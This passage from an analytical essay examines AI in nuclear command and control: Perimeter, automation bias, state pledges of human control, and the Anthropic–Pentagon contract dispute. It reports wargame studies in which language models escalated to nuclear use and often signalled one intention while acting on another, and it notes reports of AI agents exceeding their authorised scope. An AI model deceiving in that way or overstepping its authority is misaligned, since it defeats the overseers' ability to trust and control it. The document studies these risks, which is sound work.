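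An organisation can neglect a software fault as easily as a bad habit among its crews. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board found that the identification problem was already known and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went further, because it was meant to work after an attack had killed the leaders or cut them off. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and no contact with political or military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles across the country. In a 2012 account, the National Security Archive contrasted this with the American reliance on "human safeguards" and said that only Russian records can settle how Perimeter developed.

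Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version, and their superiors rejected it. In the system they built, the machine checked the conditions and officers took the last step. But those officers would have been cut off from everyone else, with orders covering exactly this situation and perhaps no independent way to check the sensor readings. Bruce Blair was uneasy that the system "put launch orders in the hands of a few, with so much automation".

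Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, saw it as a safeguard. If leaders trust that their forces can retaliate after the leaders are dead, they have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Eisenhower's predelegation served a similar purpose using only people. The argument is sound, but it addresses only a leader's incentive to hurry. Reducing that incentive gives no protection if the sensors are wrong and the leaders are out of contact for some reason other than an attack. No false activation of Perimeter is known, but this is weak evidence of safety because almost nothing about its operation is public.

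Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have frightened Washington, but another government might prefer to announce such a system. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz presented British members of Parliament and members of the public with a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats could seem more credible than threats that left the decision to people, and could make respondents more willing to back down. Survey answers are a poor guide to what a cabinet would do, but the result suggests that a reckless leader might want automation because it is dangerous.

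### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Most of these systems followed rules that people had written out. Modern AI systems learn patterns from data instead, so even their designers may not know why they gave a particular answer. In February 2025 thirty specialists discussed how they might be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports their views on the main functions:

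| Function | Possible use of AI | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and force management | Predict when equipment will fail | Little risk, real benefits |
| Early warning | Combine data from several sources | Low stakes with simple, rule-based AI |
| Communications | Check identities and signals | More risk if generative AI is involved |
| Intelligence | Combine sensor data and human reports | More risk if generative AI is involved |
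| Planning and targeting | Prepare options, identify targets | Higher risk |
| Decision support | Predict what an adversary will do | Higher risk, and the main concern |

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that early warning is not a low-stakes function. A later memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, places it among the uses of AI with significantly higher stakes.

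The workshop's participants said that the United States already uses AI in early warning. A few months later, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was unlikely to have overlooked a major programme. The two statements probably use different definitions of AI, because the workshop included older rule-based programs. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*).

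Supporters of automation can find good arguments in the record. Software can process far more satellite and radar data than people can, which could give a president several more minutes. It can also catch errors. After the false warning of June 1980, NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched its source. Such a check could have stopped the warning before anyone at SAC saw it. A program reads altitude as accurately in a battle as in an exercise. And if machines can keep communications working after an attack, leaders have less reason to launch early or to give commanders authority in advance.

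Faster analysis may not give leaders more time to think. Some workshop participants feared that it would encourage leaders to decide faster, which would speed up conflicts. The federation points out that a government can gain time by changing its doctrine. If a president did not plan to launch before enemy missiles landed, he could wait for far better evidence than any warning system can provide. That would require forces and communications that could survive the attack, which are expensive.

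Shanahan worries more about AI outside the nuclear system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence, and a mistake in the summary might reach a president through several other reports without anyone mentioning the model. In 1962 the Air Force called the Soviet missiles "mobile", which narrowed Kennedy's options in much the same way until civilians asked what the word meant. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out the more creative solutions. Nuclear planners have written such menus since 1961, but a president could send someone to Omaha to question those planners.

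### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had only the gauges, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid wrongly prompted students to act, about two-thirds did so, although the gauges contradicted the prompt.

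Missile officers may respond differently from students, and training may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little trusted it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could lead officers to trust AI too much.

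Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that operators can also make the opposite mistake, since those who distrust a system may hesitate when speed matters. After June 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to compare NORAD's warning, under most conditions, with data directly from the sensors. This is a better remedy than telling him to be more sceptical, because it gives him a way to check the warning. Similarly, Petrov doubted his computer because he knew how the satellites worked.

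The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, but no test can make an officer believe that millions of people may be about to die.

### Language models in simulated crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) also had language models play the leaders, in simulations where eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, chose actions over fourteen days. They tested each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent and erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

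In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They often signalled one intention and acted on another.

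The large difference between the two studies probably comes more from the games than from the models. Payne's players were already in a nuclear crisis and could choose from a ladder of nuclear moves, while Rivera's countries could spend two weeks negotiating and trading. Twenty-one games by one designer cannot give a reliable rate for other situations. The models also had no indication that real people would die, and their training included a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises escalate. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed considerably with details of the scenario.

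These experiments provide very little evidence about how often an AI system would start a war, and no government has proposed letting one decide. They are more useful as a warning about relying on AI for advice. If small changes in wording can alter a model's recommendations, then whoever writes the instructions has influence over the leader who reads the answer, as SAC's planners had over presidents.

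AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, also weaken the assumption that software at least does what it is told. In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. An agent can do this without any loyalty to a military service. It may carry out its task in a way that nobody thought to forbid, much as a commander may use delegated authority in a way that nobody foresaw.

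### Can anyone measure the risk?

Saltini and Pan want governments to borrow a method from nuclear power stations. Engineers would start with a possible fault, such as an AI system reporting missiles that do not exist, and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails: that other systems do not correct the data, that operators do not check the source, and that someone recommends a strike on that basis. Multiplying these chances gives the risk from that fault, and adding up the risks from all faults gives a total to compare with a limit. They suggest, as an example, a limit of one accidental launch in ten million years.

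Designers using the method would have to state which safeguards they rely on. But multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities works only if they fail independently, and in the Tornado case they did not. The crew were supposed to check the machine but had lost the link they needed to do so. A careful analysis can allow for shared causes of failure, but only if someone has thought of them. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational factors are hard to quantify.

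Eighty years without an accidental launch cannot confirm such a low limit either, so the total would rest almost entirely on the engineers' assumptions.

A more modest approach is to automate only the steps that prevent a launch and leave the rest to people. A permissive action link already does this, since it blocks an unauthorised crew without judging whether an attack is real. Kimball suggests that governments discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A person could usually override such a device if it blocked something wrongly, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. SAC would have objected, as it did to permissive action links, that a device that prevents mistaken launches might also prevent retaliation.

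## Would promises of human control change what military organisations do?

Governments have mostly answered these worries by promising that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists such statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. The statements sound alike but cover different parts of the process leading to a launch. A programmer or duty officer could not tell from any of them what to do differently.

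### What each state has promised

| State and date | What must stay human | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, November 2024 (Biden–Xi statement) | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything before and after the decision |
| United States, defence act for fiscal 2025, Section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Which actions, and whose |
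| United States, report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) | "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Where "informing" begins |
| Russia, report to the same conference (machine translation) | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with oversight by top leaders | What counts as decisive |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility", and control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Which systems are relevant |
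| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | What happens if the politicians are dead |
| France, with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Which decisions |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges others to endorse it | Whether this binds Pakistan |

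Some of these promises allow arrangements they might seem to rule out. Officers take the last step in Perimeter, so Russia could keep that system and still make its statement truthfully. The British wording is harder to reconcile with the prime minister's letter to submarine commanders, which may leave the decision to an officer, who is human but not a politician.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast transcript, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021, when he worked at the White House, that the United States should rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials found the idea odd. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, because they had bigger things to worry about. Their consent is therefore weak evidence of what the Pentagon would give up. An organisation can easily accept a limit on something it has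 no plans to do, and the limit isn't tested until it interferes with a programme that somebody wants.

American diplomats then spent about two years persuading China to say something similar. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control for Biden's National Security Council, says on the same podcast that the result was much simpler and narrower. He describes it as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of a meeting, not as an agreement. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI also included the nuclear sentence, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

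The American wording has also changed. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, while the Trump administration's 2026 report promised one "for informing and executing" them. Read literally, the older version requires a person at every critical action, but one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer one. The Arms Control Association nevertheless treats the new wording as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

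### One decision, from sensor to launch

Suppose an American satellite detects heat that could come from a missile.

1. *Sensor.* Software separates the signal from sunlight, fires and other sources of heat before anyone sees it. If "informing" the president begins here, the 2026 American report requires a person, but nobody could check every signal by hand.
2. *Warning assessment.* Officers judge whether the attack is real. The 2026 report covers this step. The Biden–Xi statement does not, so a program could declare the warning genuine.
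3. *List of options.* Planners have prepared these in advance, and a program might one day rank them or leave some out. The 2026 report requires a person here too, but someone who approves a list of three options cannot see what the program discarded.
4. *Presidential choice.* A person must make it under every American wording. It is the only step that the Biden–Xi statement covers.
5. *Transmission.* Officers confirm that the order is genuine and send it. From here on, Section 1638 calls for "positive human actions".
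6. *Launch.* Crews carry out the order. Under Section 1638 and the 2026 report a person must take part, but under the Biden–Xi statement a machine could do it.

A president could therefore keep the 2024 promise even if one machine detected the attack and classified it as real, the screen showed only one option, and another machine fired the missiles after the president approved that option.

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target. A person who can only step in to stop the weapon is "on the loop". Both terms suit a launcher with a target, but they are hard to apply to the early steps, when software is filtering signals and there is nothing to authorise.

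It is also unclear how much one presidential choice covers. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A" and then leaves autonomous weapons to find and attack their own targets. No American nuclear weapon works this way, and his scenario is perhaps thirty years away. McGuire, who suggested the original promise, says a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects that AI might make many decisions after that, "potentially even including employment decisions". This is difficult to reconcile with the words "in all cases" in both the 2022 and 2026 versions. War planners could adopt the same narrow reading as McGuire, who helped to create the promise.

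The American promise requires human control over both starting and ending nuclear use, so a strict reader might object to Kimball's automated firebreaks because no person would have decided to stop. A better rule would require human action only to proceed.

### Getting from a promise to a procedure

Nixon's 1974 directive on limited nuclear options took two years to reach the war plan, and parts of it never did. A promise of human control over AI takes more steps to carry out. An official has to turn it into a requirement that a contractor can build to. If the requirement is only that "a human shall remain in the loop", the contractor can meet it with a button marked "confirm". The contractor then has to write the software, and somebody has to test it with the people who will use it. Finally, the commands must change their training and alert procedures.

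The accidents described earlier show how little a promise of human control might achieve. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made the decision to fire itself. In June 1980 people were in control throughout, and SAC's duty officer alerted the bombers because his written instructions required it. A promise of human control would have prevented neither mistake. Better identification equipment might have helped the Patriot crew, and different instructions would have kept the duty officer from alerting the bombers.

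Some of the necessary rules exist. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive those reviews for urgent military need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive is also about weapons, so a program that summarises warnings or drafts options for a president could fall outside it.

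A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 is more concrete. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models they used, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Programmers can follow these rules, and inspectors can check whether they did. But the rules govern how people write software, and a properly reviewed program can still give an officer bad advice.

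The largest gap is that nobody has published a list of the actions that require human control. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states agree on human control but have not defined which actions it applies to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that more than sixty specialists who met that February thought uses of AI were multiplying faster than ways to test them. They thought this was partly because officials often do not know what the models can do and AI developers often do not know how nuclear operations work. Classified rules may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot tell.

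Promises of human control compete with instructions to adopt AI quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy to speed up the use of AI throughout the armed forces. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says that the command, which a four-star officer will lead, is meant to deal with a purchasing system too slow for the technology. Neither measure is about nuclear weapons, but officers who must both show progress in adopting AI and keep a general promise of human involvement will probably find the progress easier to measure.

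### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers permit any lawful use. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already in use on the department's classified networks, tried to write two exceptions into its contract, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that today's models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that national defence might one day require such weapons, and that military decisions belonged to the government, not companies. McGuire describes the company's position similarly. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic did not give way by the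 27 February deadline. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, but by 1 October C4ISRNET was reporting that an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting.

If both statements were sincere, the two sides wanted the same conduct for the time being and disagreed about who should have the power to change it. The Pentagon's case resembles Feaver's argument that elected leaders have a right to be wrong. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and a commander cannot plan around a tool whose maker might object during a crisis. In press reports that month, a defence official claimed that when the Pentagon asked whether it could use Claude against an incoming missile, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work something out. Anthropic called this false and said it had agreed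 to Claude's use for missile defence.

Anthropic could reply that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and that "any lawful use" is a loose standard when the law sets so few limits. Section 1638 is a statement of policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

Even if Anthropic had won, the contract would have done very little to safeguard nuclear command. Neither exception mentioned nuclear weapons, and a program that assesses a warning or drafts a list of options is neither a surveillance tool nor an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon can also buy from another company. The specialists who met two weeks before the deadline had suggested that AI companies set their own red lines against AI in nuclear launch authority. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would do so only if it valued the red line more than its government contracts.

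### What governments have done since 2024

The NPT conference was an obvious chance to turn separate national statements into a common one, but it ended on 22 May 2026 with no agreed document, mainly because of disputes over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), the treaty's five nuclear powers also disagreed about how to reduce nuclear risks, and China said it had no interest in the strategic stability talks that Washington proposed.

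The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI since 2024, including one in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Most nuclear-armed states voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained. Such resolutions are not binding, but they do lead governments to explain their positions. In its reply to the first resolution, Russia objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

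In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should start without a human involved.

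This understanding goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in other ways. Bessent speaks of decisions that the machine makes with people involved, rather than decisions that people make, and he did not say what makes an action "major". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. So the two governments did not even produce the matching sentences that Vaddi had counted as a win in 2024.

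On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated that day, says it is unclear whether the United States or China has taken any step to carry out the Biden–Xi statement.

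Congress has not gone much further. One committee draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act calls for a Pentagon report on its arms control work, and the other calls for a briefing on ways to reduce nuclear and space risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

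### Testing before adoption

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that five agencies write a common method for assessing AI before it enters the nuclear system. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. Both have the expertise, but Strategic Command would be judging systems that it wants, much as SAC once judged how many weapons a target needed. Testers with no stake in the result would be more credible. The Pentagon has an office for independent operational testing, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

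Tests can measure whether a person in the loop actually controls anything. Testers could feed officers false warnings that the software endorses and count how many they accept. If officers reject all of *n* false warnings, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of acceptance is below *p*, where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Testers would need 299 trials without a mistake to show in this way that officers accept fewer than one false warning in a hundred. To show a rate below one in ten thousand, they would need about 30,000, which is more than any command is likely to run with tired officers and realistic equipment. Such tests can expose a bad arrangement quickly, but they cannot prove that a good one is safe enough for nuclear weapons. Even so, a requirement that officers catch 299 false warnings out of 299 would be clearer to a contractor than a requirement for human control.

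Approval for one use of a program should not extend to other uses. In its report on the 2026 meeting, the Federation of American Scientists suggests preventing "function creep" and starting with low-risk uses such as maintenance. A program that predicts which missiles will need repair is harmless when used for maintenance. But if planners start using its predictions to decide which missiles to put in an attack option, the program affects the options given to the president, possibly without anyone having noticed the change.

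Shanahan's simpler proposal is for officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would let a president ask where a claim came from, and the Pentagon could start immediately. But readers will stop noticing the disclosure if almost every report carries one.

### Secrecy, verification and speed

Governments have good reason to keep their command systems secret, because an enemy who knew how the software worked could try to deceive it. This is a strong argument against publishing designs but a weak one against agreeing on terms or letting cleared inspectors from outside the command examine everything. Secrecy also kept the SIOP, the US plan for nuclear war, from officials who were entitled to read it.

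Agreed terms would help because governments define even "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. Su and colleagues say that in China the phrase refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition includes planning and decision-making. A joint promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications would therefore leave the two countries with different obligations. Russia is right that "meaningful human control" has no settled definition, but states could define it for a few specific actions, such as confirming a warning or releasing a launch code, without agreeing on a general definition.

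Verification is the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot see from outside whether a program or an officer judged a warning to be real, and a government could change the software as soon as they left. The Arms Control Association has suggested a binding declaration on human control, but no one has explained how states would check compliance. Still, much of the benefit of human control does not depend on whether the other side complies. If American officers can catch a false alarm, the United States is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever China does with its own software. A government can also check its own human control by testing its officers and reading its procedures.

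The objection about speed is strongest when missiles may land within fifteen minutes and every human check takes some of that time. One of the specialists at the 2026 meeting answered that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. That does little to reassure a commander who believes his missiles are about to be destroyed. But a president considering first use usually has more time. Governments could require several human checks for first use and fewer for retaliation, but no published promise makes that distinction.
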